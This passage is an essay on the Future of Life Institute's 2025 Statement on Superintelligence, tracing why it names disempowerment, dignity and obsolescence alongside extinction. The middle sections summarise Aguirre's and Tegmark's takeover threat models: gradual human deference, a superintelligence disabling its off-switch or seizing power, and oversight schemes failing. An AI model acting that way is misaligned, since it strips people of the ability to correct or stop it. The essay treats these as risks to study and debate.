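# Why the Future of Life Institute's case against superintelligence names dignity and disempowerment as well as extinction

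## What did the statement say, and how did it differ from earlier warnings?

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter released by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on building AI far more capable than any human. FLI is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer AI and other powerful technologies away from large-scale disaster. A 2023 public warning about AI, organised by another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, named only one danger, human extinction. FLI's statement also names extinction but lists it last, after harms that people could survive, including the loss of their livelihoods, freedom and dignity.

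The letter has two parts. A preamble headed "Context" contains the list, and the call that people signed appears below it.

### The list of concerns

FLI begins the preamble by acknowledging that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It then says that many leading companies also aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is demanding, since an AI system that beats every mathematician and programmer would not meet it if some people could still plan, negotiate or run a laboratory better.

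FLI writes that the companies' goal has raised concerns, which it lists in this order: economic obsolescence; disempowerment; the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and human extinction. FLI does not say who holds these concerns or how likely it considers each outcome.

The letter also does not explain its terms. Economic obsolescence would mean that human work has little or no market value because AI does it better or more cheaply. Disempowerment means that people lose real influence over their economy, their governments and their future, which can happen even if they are alive and comfortable. Loss of control is narrower and means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems themselves. Dignity, the worth of a person as a person, is the vaguest term, and the letter does not explain how a machine might damage it.

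FLI describes the concerns as "ranging from" economic obsolescence to national security risks "and even potential human extinction". The wording implies a scale, but perhaps FLI put a mild concern at one end and the most extreme at the other, with no order in between. The two ends would fit a scale of rising severity, or one of falling likelihood, since only extinction is called "potential". National security, which comes after loss of control, fits neither. It is hard to see why a threat to one country should be graver than all of humanity losing control of its machines, and a hostile state with a powerful AI system seems no less likely than a general loss of control.

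In the press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote of concerns "beginning with economic displacement and disempowerment" and closing with "even the possibility of human extinction". "Beginning with" could mean that economic harm will arrive first, or just that it is the first item on the list. Hardin also softened some of the preamble's terms. Hardin wrote of displacement, which is losing a job to a machine, where the preamble has economic obsolescence, which is having no work left to sell. The release also has an "erosion" of dignity and control where the preamble has losses.

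The release needs some care as a source. FLI's website now dates it 27 March 2026, but in it Hardin announces the launch as happening that day, and O'Brien's (2025) *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* covered the launch for the Associated Press on 22 October 2025. Hardin also defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, whereas the statement uses "essentially all". Under Hardin's looser definition, a system could qualify even if people remained better at many such tasks.

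FLI has used the same build-up to extinction elsewhere. On its *About us* page, it warns that badly managed technologies could produce catastrophes, "perhaps even pushing us to the brink of extinction". In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, submitted to a US Senate forum on AI, Tegmark (2023) warned that a country which won the race to superintelligence could still lose "our social stability, security, and possibly even our species". In both passages, "even" clearly marks extinction as both the worst outcome and the least certain. FLI's text does not make clear whether the order ranks the harms by severity, by likelihood or not at all, so it does not prove that FLI thinks extinction is improbable or secondary.

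### The call and its conditions

The part that people signed is thirty words long and mentions no harms. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence. It would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". Threats to jobs, liberty and dignity, and the risk of extinction, appear only in the preamble. Someone who fears just one of these can therefore sign without endorsing the others, and the signatories did give different reasons for signing. FLI doesn't specify who would measure the consensus, which public has to agree, or how strongly, and people immediately complained about the vagueness.

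Both conditions must hold before the prohibition ends. FLI does not tie either one to a particular harm, but it is fairly natural to read them as addressing different harms. Suppose scientists agreed that a company could build a superintelligence that would reliably do what its owners told it to do, and stop when told to. That would meet the demand for scientific consensus. It would also deal with loss of control, and with extinction caused by a machine that nobody can steer.

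Most of the listed harms could occur even if a superintelligence were fully controllable. It could still do every job more cheaply than a person can. Its owners could gather power that nobody else can check, a government could use it to watch its citizens, and a rival state would have every reason to fear it. Public buy-in is the only condition in FLI's scheme that addresses these harms. If the people affected can object anywhere in that scheme, they can do so by withholding their support.

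The match is imperfect because "safely" can be read broadly. In a comment for the press release, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, asked for AI that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what people want, while malicious use means that it does what someone with harmful aims wants. If safety includes malicious use, the scientific consensus would already have to cover much of the worry about surveillance. Public buy-in requires consent but doesn't guarantee protection. The public could knowingly accept mass unemployment in exchange for cheap medicine, which would meet the condition without removing the harm.

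The organisers and signatories stressed different halves of the call. In a comment that O'Brien and Hardin both quoted, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That description fits the demand for scientific consensus but leaves out public buy-in. Aguirre emphasised consent, complaining in the press release that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". His complaint would apply even to a company that had solved the problem of control.

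Public buy-in is also the newer of the two demands, at least compared with what Tegmark proposed to the senators two years earlier. He wanted the US government to refuse any licence for superintelligence until developers had sufficient protocols "to keep these systems in check", but he did not require public support. He also defined superintelligence differently then, as AI so far beyond human ability that humans "by definition" cannot effectively control it. Under that definition, there could never be a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be controlled, so the 2025 prohibition would be permanent. The statement defines superintelligence by capability alone, so scientists might one day find a way to control it.

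The signatories were an unusually varied group. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed alongside Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Soon after the launch, the blogger thezvi reproduced the statement in its current wording and counted 32,214 signatures in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By the end of October the total was almost 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

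In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported 71,390 signatures on the statement's own page, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign site Ekō. Higher totals also circulate, including the 134,015 that the institute showed in its general list of open letters in June 2026. It did not explain the difference there. That list also dates the statement to 22 September 2025, a month before its release.

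### The warnings of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023, is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that the statement was kept short because a longer text can bury its core message and "people might object to small details". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks also hoped to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and about what to do. His remark to Roose that a large menu "dilutes the message" was about policy interventions, but his worry about small details would count against a long list of harms.

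The Center for AI Safety was concerned about more than extinction. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as "immediate AI risks", and then asked governments and industry to confront the threat to human existence as well. So disempowerment was already under discussion in 2023, but Hendrycks treated it as a present problem, and the sentence people signed did not mention it. Meyer objected to this narrowness. He worried more about AI slowly fraying society, as he thought social media had done, and the sentence did not mention that either. The Center has since made its focus on extinction plainer. By November 2026 it had retitled the page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

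FLI's 2025 preamble closely follows the one the Center wrote in 2023. In each, the organisers introduce a "succinct statement below", which they hope will create "common knowledge" that more and more experts and other prominent people share a view. Common knowledge means that people not only agree but also know that the others agree. In 2023 the shared view was that some severe risks deserve to be taken seriously, and in 2025 it was opposition to "a rush to superintelligence". FLI kept the format but put a list of harms first and added a demand, which made it harder to win AI developers' support. The Center had asked for no policy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. In 2025 Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers, but he told O'Brien that he did not expect them to sign.

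*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March that year, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. None of the major companies did so. The 2025 prohibition concerns a kind of system that nobody had yet built, and it lasts until the conditions are met rather than for a fixed period. thezvi placed it between the 2023 letter and that year's one-sentence statement on extinction, as more prescriptive than the statement but not a call to halt ordinary AI work.

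The harms covered in the pause letter, though, are much closer to those in the statement. FLI built its case there by asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of our civilization. The letter thus already included obsolescence and loss of control, and its mention of fulfilling jobs suggests a worry about more than income. FLI added that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to the statement's later demand for public buy-in.

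The word "extinction" does not appear in the pause letter. "Replace us" may hint at it, and in a footnote FLI cites work on AI as an existential risk, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But someone who read only the body of the letter would find warnings about jobs and control, and no explicit warning that everyone might die. Compared with this letter, FLI in 2025 added extinction, dignity, civil liberties and national security to a warning that was already broad, rather than broadening a warning about extinction.

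Other FLI texts are just as broad. Critics of the pause letter suspected that FLI cared little about present harms. Within days, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded by listing harms that included discrimination, misinformation, damage to labour and the concentration of economic power. FLI wrote that these and the larger risks "are not mutually exclusive challenges". The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) opposed AI that endangers humanity on a large scale, "including via power concentration".

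The vocabulary goes back further, to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 principles that came out of a conference on beneficial AI. They include compatibility with "human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity", human choice over what to delegate to machines, and broadly shared prosperity. The principles list dignity under "Ethics and Values", as a standard for the design of AI systems in general, and place existential risk and superintelligence under a separate heading, "Longer-term Issues". The 2025 statement gives the loss of dignity as one of its reasons for not building superintelligence.

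## Why would superintelligence be a loss even if everyone survived?

FLI's statement lists harms that people could survive, but it contains no argument for any of them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, had made a much fuller case seven months earlier in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He argues that superintelligence would take away humanity's power to run its own affairs, and that this would be a loss even if the machines treated people well. He presents these as his own opinions, compatible with FLI's official position but not a statement of it. The essay is therefore good evidence of how one of the organisers thinks, but weaker evidence of what FLI meant by each word in the preamble.

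### How people would hand over control

"AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI at about human level. Aguirre instead uses the letters for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts an AI system as AGI if it can act without supervision, work across most fields and perform at least as well as top human experts. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superb at one task. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only humans combined all three properties. He calls anything well beyond AGI superintelligence.

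The combination lets a machine take over a whole job. A program that drafts contracts makes a lawyer faster, but someone still has to talk to the client and notice what is missing. A system that does all of this replaces the lawyer. Aguirre thinks this is why companies want AGI. Few people will pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but an employer will pay that much to replace a worker, and wages make up a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. He cites OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

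Aguirre cited scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many academic subjects, as evidence that such systems were close. The scores reported at the time were 27% and 35%, and he thought it quite unlikely that any individual person could do as well.

He next argues that competition will push people to let AI systems decide once those systems make better and faster decisions than people do. Companies, armies and political parties will give up control, he writes, "because they cannot afford not to". He already sees a mild version of this in students who use AI for assignments because their classmates do, and in artists and programmers who fear that others will undercut their rates.

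Aguirre imagines a chief executive who gets an AGI aide after her competitors do. It works at many times human speed, and she can see that it achieves what she wanted, but she understands very little of how. It also starts to advise her on what to do next, and the advice is good "over and over again". Aguirre asks at what point her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead".

This can happen even if the AI system never lies or disobeys. The executive keeps her title and legal authority, but she no longer has a good reason to use that authority. If she overrules an adviser that is nearly always right, she should expect worse results, and a board that notices will want someone who approves the AI's advice faster. A general whose enemy has put AI in command is in the same position, but has less time to think.

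So far she is still getting what she wants, so it is fair to ask what she has lost. Aguirre writes that the process ends with people finding one day that they are not in charge of much, and that they cannot turn off the systems in charge, just as they cannot turn off the internet or capitalism. He calls this the more positive version. He expects some uncontrolled systems to also seize power, since power helps with almost any goal. Either way, the US government would lose control of the United States, and the Communist Party would lose control of China.

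The claim that competition leads to delegation is much better supported than the claim that nobody could reverse that delegation. Companies abandon tools that don't work well, and the law can keep people in roles that competition would eliminate, for example by requiring a doctor to sign a prescription. But a doctor who always agrees with the machine may have no role left beyond signing.

### Harms that obedient AI would still cause

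Aguirre also lists twelve ways AGI could disrupt civilisation, and calls the list incomplete. He expects it to disrupt labour too fast for society to adjust, causing far greater inequality at the very least, and perhaps mass unemployment. A few private companies could come to hold more power than nation states. Convincing fakes could make it impossible to know what is real, and people could stop understanding the systems they depend on. Lawsuits that cost almost nothing to file could overwhelm the courts. Human culture could effectively end, once nonhuman minds create or select most of what people read, watch and hear. Governments and companies could watch and manipulate whole populations, and elections could lose so much credibility that something else replaces democracy. The rest of the list covers self-replicating software, markets that run too fast for anyone to follow, weapons expertise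 for terrorists and rogue states, and an arms race.

He is most specific about wages. Citing models by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, he writes that productivity and wages both rise while machines take over parts of people's jobs, but that once AI replaces whole workers, wages collapse even as productivity keeps rising. This gives the preamble's "economic obsolescence" a fairly exact meaning.

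For each harm, Aguirre proposes three questions. Would highly capable, autonomous and general AI allow it in a way or on a scale that was impossible before? Would anyone benefit from causing it? Do existing institutions effectively prevent it? If the answers are yes, yes and no, he thinks we have a big problem.

Mass surveillance is one example. Cameras and phone records already exist, but a government doesn't have enough officials to study everyone's. AGI would remove that limit, since a highly capable system could watch each citizen constantly. Governments that fear their opponents would benefit, as would companies that want to influence customers. Whether anything would restrain them depends on the country. Courts and privacy laws restrain some governments and not others, and Aguirre says that the market offers no natural incentive to prevent surveillance. This is a reason for concern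 in many places, but it doesn't show how likely such surveillance is, and it leaves out the technology's benefits and any new laws that people might pass in response.

As with the harms on FLI's list, most of these would remain even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. Developers train their systems to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a bomb. But Aguirre argues that lost jobs, concentrated power and the replacement of human culture are "just results of using the systems in permitted ways that profit their providers". For example, a company can replace its accountants with AI without misusing the system.

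Aguirre distinguishes two kinds of aligned AI. An obedient system is loyal to its user, while a "sovereign" one follows its own goals but acts broadly in the interest of humanity. Obedient AI prevents none of the harms of permitted use. A sovereign system might prevent them, by refusing to spy or by limiting its owner's power, but only by overruling people. If Aguirre is right, we can't avoid both problems just by improving alignment.

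Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, similarly thinks the fundamental danger of catastrophe is the power superintelligence would confer, and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, rather than AI going rogue. On that view, even extinction is partly a problem of people using AI in ways that are permitted, or at least of AI doing what it is told.

The race to superintelligence could also lead to war. If one country seems about to build AGI, its rivals have a reason to attack, either because they expect the AGI to obey and fear its owner or because they expect it to disobey and fear the AGI itself. Aguirre sees four ways for such a race to end: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence together. He thinks all but the first lead to catastrophic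 conflict or victory for AI.

### Why Aguirre thinks nobody could control superintelligence

The executive in Aguirre's first example gives up control because doing so is profitable. Aguirre also argues that people could not control a superintelligence however determined they were. He asks you to imagine that you run a large company in which everyone else works at a hundred times your speed. In one of your eight-hour days, each employee does 800 hours of work, or twenty ordinary weeks, so their reports would be out of date before you could read them.

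A superintelligence would also think in ways its owners could not follow, so Aguirre compares a person in charge of one to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws said "do what the fern wants", the fern could not control anything, and he wonders how long the bylaw would last.

He supports the analogy with Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory. In his rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system has degrees of freedom. Suppose 100 different things can go wrong with a machine and each needs its own correction. A controller with only 10 possible responses cannot hold the machine to fewer than 10 outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, it needs all 100 responses. A superintelligence could do far more things than a person could anticipate or respond to.

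But the law covers only the variety that affects what the controller cares about. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on or off keeps a room warm without controlling each molecule of air. Someone who only wanted a superintelligence to stop when told might likewise need only one switch. A system with its own plans, however, would have a reason to disable the switch, and would probably be better at disabling it than people would be at preventing that. Control therefore depends on the system's goals as much as on the number of controls people have.

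Some AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help them align the next. In a footnote, Aguirre imagines the fern charming a six-year-old into writing instructions for a slightly older child, who passes them on, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but the company would end up doing what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders happened to care about ferns.

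Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". He explains in another footnote that he chose "approaches" because the results behind the claim are less thorough and less well checked than results in pure mathematics. He also hopes that someone might build a general intelligence by entirely different methods, with provable safety properties. So his argument is strong against systems like today's, but it doesn't prove that every possible machine would be uncontrollable.

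Three weeks after the statement, the Future of Life Institute published Aguirre's follow-up, *Control Inversion* (2025). It defines control as people's ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. This list, which the earlier essay lacked, makes the claim easier to test, since a developer can try to show how each ability would survive. Aguirre argues that a superintelligence would outmanoeuvre people who tried to restrain it, that it would be too fast and complex for them to direct even if its aims were good, and that competition would keep developers from building strong controls.

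In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) discusses the analogy of the slow chief executive, who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. Several working weeks pass at the company while the executive sleeps, so even well-meaning employees find ways around the absent boss and gradually take over the decisions. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies building these AI systems, and still finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

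*Control Inversion* also separates control from alignment more sharply than the essay does. A perfectly benevolent superintelligence could still be beyond anyone's control. Aguirre allows that developers might in theory keep control by building formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove, and expanding those systems' abilities slowly, but this would need "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices".

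### The alternative

In the essay, Aguirre wants people to build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of his three properties and stays under human control. To keep developers from building more than that, he would cap the computation that goes into any system at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and its running speed at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. He would also impose strict liability on anyone who builds a system with all three properties, and require licences that get harder to obtain as systems become more capable.

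He thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" without superintelligence. AlphaFold needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, and researchers can use tools like it to find new medicines. He accepts that cures would come more slowly and that this is a real loss. He also expects Tool AI to displace many workers over a period of years and to make manipulation worse, and he says only that people can probably manage this. Many of the harms he lists would therefore also come from AI he would permit, but he thinks people would still be able to do something about them.

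On the website for *Keep the Future Human*, Stuart Russell reduces the essay to three points, the first being that creating AGI is "suicidal". Aguirre's own list of likely results is broader, ending with "the irrelevance or cessation of the human species". He treats either irrelevance or extinction as reason enough to stop. Most people would see an enormous difference between the two, so anyone who counts irrelevance as a disaster has to explain what is so bad about it.

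### What "dignity" adds

Aguirre does not use "dignity" to explain why superintelligence would be a loss even if everyone survived. The word occurs only twice in his essay, both times in "data dignity", a proposal that AI companies pay the people whose data trained their systems.

Dignity can mean a worth that every person has, however useful or clever they are. It can also mean governing your own life.

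Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, is the only signatory who used the word "dignity" in the comments Hardin collected. She said that superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity", and asked for AI that "serves dignity and justice". Since she also spoke of human rights and inequality, she probably meant the equal worth of persons. The evangelical leaders sound more concerned with control. Walter Kim warned against a rush to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control", and Johnnie Moore made the same complaint about machines that think better than people. Moore called building them "immoral" as well as dangerous, which suggests he would object even if they passed a safety test, but he did not say why. Tegmark later gave dignity as the reason some faith leaders signed.

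A separate open letter from Oxford, which opens with a Bible verse, is much clearer about moral worth. The *Oxford Oath and open letter text* commits its signatories to the dignity of every human person and states that intelligence does not give artificial systems "equality of moral worth with humans".

But if intelligence doesn't give people their worth, being less intelligent than a machine can't take it away. Someone who loses every chess game to a computer, or whose career is taken over by one, matters exactly as much as before. So it would be strange to list this kind of dignity among the things superintelligence could destroy.

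Superintelligence could change whether anyone respects that worth. We call torture an attack on dignity even though it doesn't make its victim worth less. Rulers who no longer needed people's labour, taxes or military service would have less reason to care what people wanted, and might treat them as if it didn't matter. That is a serious danger, but FLI's list already includes concentrated power and lost liberties. "Dignity" here describes what is wrong with those harms and doesn't add another.

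People can lose the power to govern their own lives. The chief executive who always clicks "yes" has lost none of her worth, but she no longer runs her company. Deferring to someone else doesn't always cause this kind of loss. Patients follow their doctors' advice without giving up their dignity, partly because they can ask for a second opinion or refuse the treatment. If Aguirre is right, nobody could do the same with a superintelligence, because nobody could judge its reasons or switch it off. The claim that superintelligence would take away dignity in this sense therefore depends on his argument about control.

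It is also unclear whose self-government is at stake. Most people have never had much say in running the world. Under a kind superintelligence, they could still choose a partner, a faith and a way to spend the day, perhaps more freely than someone who now works two jobs. Humanity as a whole would have lost control of its future, but that alone would not show that each person had lost dignity.

Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI announced with a broad coalition in March 2026, want AI that will "enhance human dignity" and want humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions". They oppose any development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". In a supplement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, calls work "an essential element of human dignity". Making workers economically obsolete would threaten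 dignity in that sense. But retired people and children have dignity without jobs, so the unions' point is more convincing as a claim about what gives many adults standing and purpose.

### Would it matter if people fared well?

Aguirre concedes that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI "might end up being a good world for humans to be in", but he objects that "it wouldn't be our world". He writes that even in the best case, machines would think, plan, decide and create for us, and we would be "spoiled children".

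Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is more hopeful. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate about the statement, Ball said there are "many worlds in which humans can thrive" alongside things that are better than them at various intellectual tasks. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have largely solved mathematics, and will write code and reason about law better than any human, without the dangers Tegmark fears.

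Ball and Aguirre disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Ball describes AI that outperforms people at various tasks, while FLI's definition of superintelligence covers essentially all tasks. People could easily thrive alongside a system that beats them at mathematics and law if they still ran the institutions that used it. Aguirre is arguing about a system that leaves them no such role. Ball also expects societies to adapt, as they have to earlier technologies, whereas Aguirre thinks they would need much more time.

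Ball does care about agency. His nightmare is a tyranny in which a small group controls the technology and a large underclass has "very low practical agency", and he worries that licensing AI would make it more likely. So he and Aguirre agree that people can survive and still lose something important, but they disagree about what would cause the loss. Tegmark's appeal in the debate was more about value. He asked why humans, after working for so long to become "captains of our own ship", should throw that away.

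It is hard to settle by argument how much control is worth to people who are otherwise doing well. Many nations have chosen independence when foreign rule might have left them richer. But many people have also moved to rich countries where they will never have a vote, and think the move was worth it. Those migrants can usually go home, though, whereas Aguirre thinks superintelligence would be irreversible.

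He does not rule out such a bargain for ever. Humanity may one day decide that "running the world is better left to the machines", he writes, if it can convince itself that they will do a better job and treat people well. He insists that this decision should follow a global discussion and a much deeper scientific understanding of AI, and should not come out of a race between companies. His objection is therefore largely about consent, much like the statement's demand for public buy-in. But if the handover were permanent, the generation that agreed to it would be deciding for everyone born afterwards, who would have no more say than if a company had decided for them.

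## Why did FLI give many reasons instead of extinction alone?

Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre seems to have explained directly how FLI chose the harms in the preamble. Around the launch, they talked about why superintelligence would be bad even if everyone survived, which is a reason to list other harms besides extinction. They also talked about why such different people had signed. That explains how the coalition held together, but it doesn't show whether FLI wrote the list to attract it.

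### Harms that matter without extinction

Tegmark came closest to explaining the list the week after the launch, in The World's interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He asked people to think of superintelligence as a new robot species, "regardless of whether we're extinct or not". He said he wants his two-year-old son to have a meaningful future "even if he doesn't get driven to extinction", and that includes not being economically obsolete. He also objected to Sam Altman's idea that people should merge with machines, because nobody had asked his family whether they wanted to.

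Tegmark's comparisons with animals suggest how the harms fit together. People keep tigers in cages, and they have hunted a kind of rhino to extinction. They could do both because they are smarter than the animals, but the tigers are still alive. On this view, humans would first lose control to something smarter, and its goals would then determine whether they died out or lived on without power. A warning about extinction alone would leave out the second outcome, which Tegmark also fears. But this argument better supports a list that starts with loss of control, and FLI's list puts it after jobs, civil liberties and dignity.

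The same view came up in Tegmark's debate with Dean Ball, when Shapira asked both men for their "P(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Ball asked if doom meant human extinction, and Shapira said it could be anything on roughly that scale. Tegmark then asked, "Would a permanent 1984 also count?", but nobody answered. He meant an unending surveillance state like the one in George Orwell's novel.

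Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark said it was "definitely over 90% that we lose control" if companies remain free to launch superintelligence without regulation. Shapira summed this up as "0.1% versus 90%", which misstated Ball's figure and compared two different events. Tegmark was estimating the chance of losing control, not of extinction. He supported his figure with a paper he wrote with MIT students on recursive scalable oversight, which he called the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence. The approach failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Later in the debate he called his figure a P(doom), so he apparently counts losing control as doom whether or not people die.

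Tegmark did something similar in April 2026, on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, the panellists discussed Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Tegmark said his own figure was higher, but it was for "civilizational collapse", which some people could survive.

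In his comment for Hardin's press release, Aguirre stressed consent and complained that companies were racing towards AI "designed to replace people". He gave three objections, only one of them about safety: the race was out of step with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders "feel is right".

### Why the signatories signed

In the debate, Ball predicted that many signatories had vaguer worries than Tegmark's. Tegmark, who had talked to many of the first people to sign, agreed that their reasons varied. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. As Tegmark put it, a government has been overthrown whether a foreign power or a superintelligence does it. This may be why the preamble lists national security as well as control.

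Populists on the left and right both feared that American workers would become obsolete and depend on handouts, but they disagreed about whose handouts would be worse. Tegmark said conservatives regard a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as socialism. He said people like Sanders are more troubled by handouts from companies, which would give a tiny group in San Francisco more power than anyone has ever had.

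According to Tegmark, the faith leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity, and they also objected on religious grounds. He said that people in San Francisco joke about superintelligence as a god, and that believers wonder why they should help "some atheists" build a new one "to run the show". The religious objection would apply even if a superintelligence treated everyone with respect.

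It is unclear whether Sanders signed the statement. Tegmark named him while explaining the signatories' motives, but Hardin's release does not mention him, and FLI would have had good reason to publicize such a famous senator's signature. He could have signed later, or Tegmark could have been citing him as someone with the same fear.

Sanders's reasons are also broader than the one Tegmark attributed to him. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes his call that September for a permanent ban on minds "capable of operating independently beyond our control". He also objected to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". At the April panel, he had cited the 2023 statement on extinction and complained that the Senate was not seriously discussing the threat. Sanders worries about power, control and extinction, so Tegmark oversimplifies when he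 divides the harms among different groups.

The signatories' comments are a useful check on Tegmark's account. Hardin quoted eleven signatories from outside FLI, and only two of them mentioned extinction. These were Stuart Russell and Mark Beall, who pointed to AI researchers' warnings. Four worried explicitly about machines that people could not control, including the actor Stephen Fry and the former White House official Jon Wolfsthal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari expected superintelligence to break "the very operating system of human civilization". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and turns people into "slop junkies", which has little to do with superintelligence. FLI chose which comments to publish, so they aren't evidence of how common each motive was, but they show that FLI was willing to launch the statement with very little talk of extinction.

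FLI was pleased with the mix of signatories. In its newsletter, it asked who would have predicted Steve Bannon and Susan Rice "signing the same open letter". Tegmark told The World that concern about a future in which people survive but are obsolete was "the key reason" for such a diverse set of signatories. He was explaining why people signed, and did not say that FLI had added obsolescence to win them over. FLI had been writing about dignity since 2017 and about lost jobs since 2023, so it didn't need Bannon or the evangelical leaders to suggest either concern.

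### Racing as the dividing line

FLI accepted a range of reasons for opposing superintelligence but was much stricter about the conclusion. On the day of the launch, Tegmark published a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that divided their community into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on the same forum, quotes his definitions. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members think someone will build it anyway and would rather their own company or country built it first. Camp B opposes racing because of some combination of "uncontrollable", "1984", "disempowerment" and "extinction".

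This division puts someone who fears only a permanent police state in Camp B, along with someone who expects everyone to die. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely may well be in Camp A if they work for a company that is racing. Agreement about extinction evidently did not settle whether to race, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction and carried on building more powerful systems.

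This explains the demand for a prohibition better than it explains the list of harms. If FLI had called for the same prohibition and named only extinction, the companies would have had just as much reason not to sign, but people who mainly feared poverty or tyranny would have had less reason to join. The list makes the most sense as a way to unite everyone who already opposed the race, though Tegmark did not put it that way.

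*Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls the division into camps counterproductive and proposes two plans instead. Its author is pessimistic about alignment and wants to stop the race, so the disagreement with Tegmark is mostly about tactics. Plan 1 is to seek international coordination to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can think Plan 1 is unlikely to succeed, put most of their effort into Plan 2, and still sign a statement in favour of Plan 1. The author also thinks far more money goes into Plan 2, so extra support for Plan 1 could do more good even if it is less likely to succeed.

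The author worries that asking researchers to pick a side will drive some of them away. Many who sincerely work on Plan 2 share a community with people who mainly want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first. If opposing the race comes to mean joining the other side, the sincere researchers may stay with their colleagues. One commenter replied that the plans do conflict, because people who aren't trying to stop the race and think they take alignment more seriously than others will want to race faster.

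Tegmark's division fits companies better than individuals, because a company has to decide whether to train the next system, while a researcher can study how to control that system and also want it to be illegal.

### What FLI's poll found

FLI released a national poll with the statement, and Tegmark used it to argue that almost everyone was on his side. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The sample was weighted to match the population, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. The description also said that proponents promise enormous benefits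 and critics warn of extreme risks.

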